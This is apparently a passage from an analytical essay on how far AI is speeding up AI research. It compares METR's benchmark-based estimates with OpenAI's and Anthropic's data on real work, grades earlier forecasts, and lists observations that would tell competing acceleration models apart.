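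Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then 223, then 1,429. It grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. The trend in the field's best score can bend upward for the same reason when a fast-improving company takes the lead. METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

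### Two hours of real work

OpenAI's November figures describe what agents finish without help. Agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, but the rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and only 25 per cent for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that real work lags behind benchmark trends. The level of OpenAI's results supports this claim. Its agents' time horizon on real tasks was about two hours in October, compared with METR's 27 hours on benchmark tasks.

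The gap matters less for the growth rate. Going from two hours to 27 takes 3.75 doublings, or 13.5 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Real work in October 2026 was therefore about where benchmarks had been in the late summer of 2025, when GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours. If the delay stays at 13.5 months, real work will have the same doubling time as the benchmarks.

If real work improves more slowly, the gap widens. Suppose the horizon on real work doubles every five months while the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6. After two years, the benchmark horizon would be about 2,700 hours and the real-work horizon 56 hours. With a constant delay, the real-work horizon would be about 200 hours. From March to October, OpenAI's data implied a doubling every three to five months, which fits either case. The slow growth at 80 per cent success between June and October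 is some evidence for Naam's view, but it covers only four months.

Counting only the tasks AI completes unaided also understates how much it helps. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, and an agent that fails to finish a task may still write most of the code for it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI takes part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Claude leads 26 per cent of the total, which means it completes most of the task from a short instruction under human supervision. Anthropic does not rate Claude as fully autonomous in any area it measured.

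Naam's argument also applies to METR's main measurement, since the index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. METR accepts that this may exaggerate the acceleration, but argues that the index may also understate it, because it has sometimes missed real gains. Growth in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, yet AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

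The OpenAI and Anthropic results are compatible, because agents can be unreliable on half a day's work and still make the people who use them much faster. Anthropic's speed-up is more relevant to a forecast of AI research, while OpenAI's completion rates are a better guide to when people could leave the work to AI.

### Earlier forecasts, graded

In a pilot study that METR ran in 2025, AI experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. It is too early to judge either forecast, because METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration covers only Anthropic and the deadline is still years away.

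The estimate is still a reason to raise both forecasts. Suppose a doubling by late 2026 is four times as likely if progress is heading for a threefold acceleration as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the experts' forecast would then rise from 20 to 50 per cent, and the superforecasters' from 8 to 26 per cent. The factor of four is an assumption, but any factor above one would raise both forecasts.

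In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that reality had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, an event it puts in January 2027 would arrive between March and October 2027. But 80,000 Hours points out that the doubling in speed METR found in October 2026 does not happen in the scenario until early 2027. On that measure, reality was running at about 120 per cent of the scenario's pace. A single percentage for a whole scenario therefore hides differences between its parts, including the effect of AI on research, which matters most for what happens next.

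Forecasters who expected little speed-up did worse. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It was sound to make the second figure lower, since progress also depends on compute and other inputs, and the estimate may have been right at the time. By October, METR's figures implied a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, said he had been seriously wrong.

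Kwa's model from February can also be partly tested. It implies that the ratio of automated to unautomated research, f/(1−f), doubles about every nine months, with a range of 5 to 14. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, which is at least five doublings of that ratio in six months. OpenAI's completion rates, converted to the same ratio, give a doubling every four to five months. Neither company measures quite what Kwa meant by automation, and many similar tasks can become automatable at about the same time. Still, both results suggest faster automation than his midpoint.

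### Observations that would separate the models

The easiest test will be to check the next year of index scores. If Anthropic's old rate was 13.6 points a year, two years of old progress is about 27 points. According to 80,000 Hours, if the speed-up kept compounding, the next two years' worth of progress would take six months, the two years' worth after that would take three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to 12 months. Cotra likewise argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

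| Pace after October 2026 | Points a year | Next 27 points complete |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate returns | 14 | October 2028 |
| 1.4 times the old rate (Ord) | 19 | March 2028 |
| 1.9 times the old rate (METR) | 26 | November 2027 |
| Time for each 27 points keeps halving | rising | April 2027 |

Compounding would be visible by spring 2027, but separating Ord's reading from METR's will take longer. The two readings differ by about three points after six months and seven after a year, while Epoch AI's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about seven points wide. Using several models would narrow that uncertainty.

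Index scores alone cannot identify the cause of a change in pace. These observations would help with that:

- **Progress per unit of research spending.** After an allowance for duplicated work, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the last, so the cost of two successive doublings would give β directly. The spending has to include AI labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, so a count of staff alone would make research look much too cheap.
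- **What happens when one input slows.** A data centre might open late, or a company might move chips from experiments to customers. If A soon slows although the number of agents keeps rising, labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute. If A keeps its pace for a year or two, either labour can replace experiments or the effect of earlier growth has not yet faded. A fixed doubling time allows for no slowdown at all.
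- **The effect of each new model on research.** A lab could give a new model to randomly chosen teams first and compare their results. Gains that stay near 9 per cent per ECI point would leave the loop below the 15 per cent threshold in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and rising gains would bring it closer.
- **Progress at companies with weaker agents.** *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets much less speed-up from AI because its models are worse at coding and at working as agents. If its progress has accelerated as much as Anthropic's, AI help is probably not the main cause. The comparison fails if DeepMind's researchers mostly use Claude.
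- **The budget at which agents stop improving.** On the NanoGPT contest, people became as cost-effective as the best agents after at most $3,000 of spending. If that figure climbs quickly with each generation, agents are reaching harder discoveries. If it stays flat, each new model brings a limited gain.
- **The delay between benchmarks and real work.** Real tasks were about 13.5 months behind in October 2026. A steady delay would support extrapolating the benchmark trend to research work, and a growing one would support Naam.
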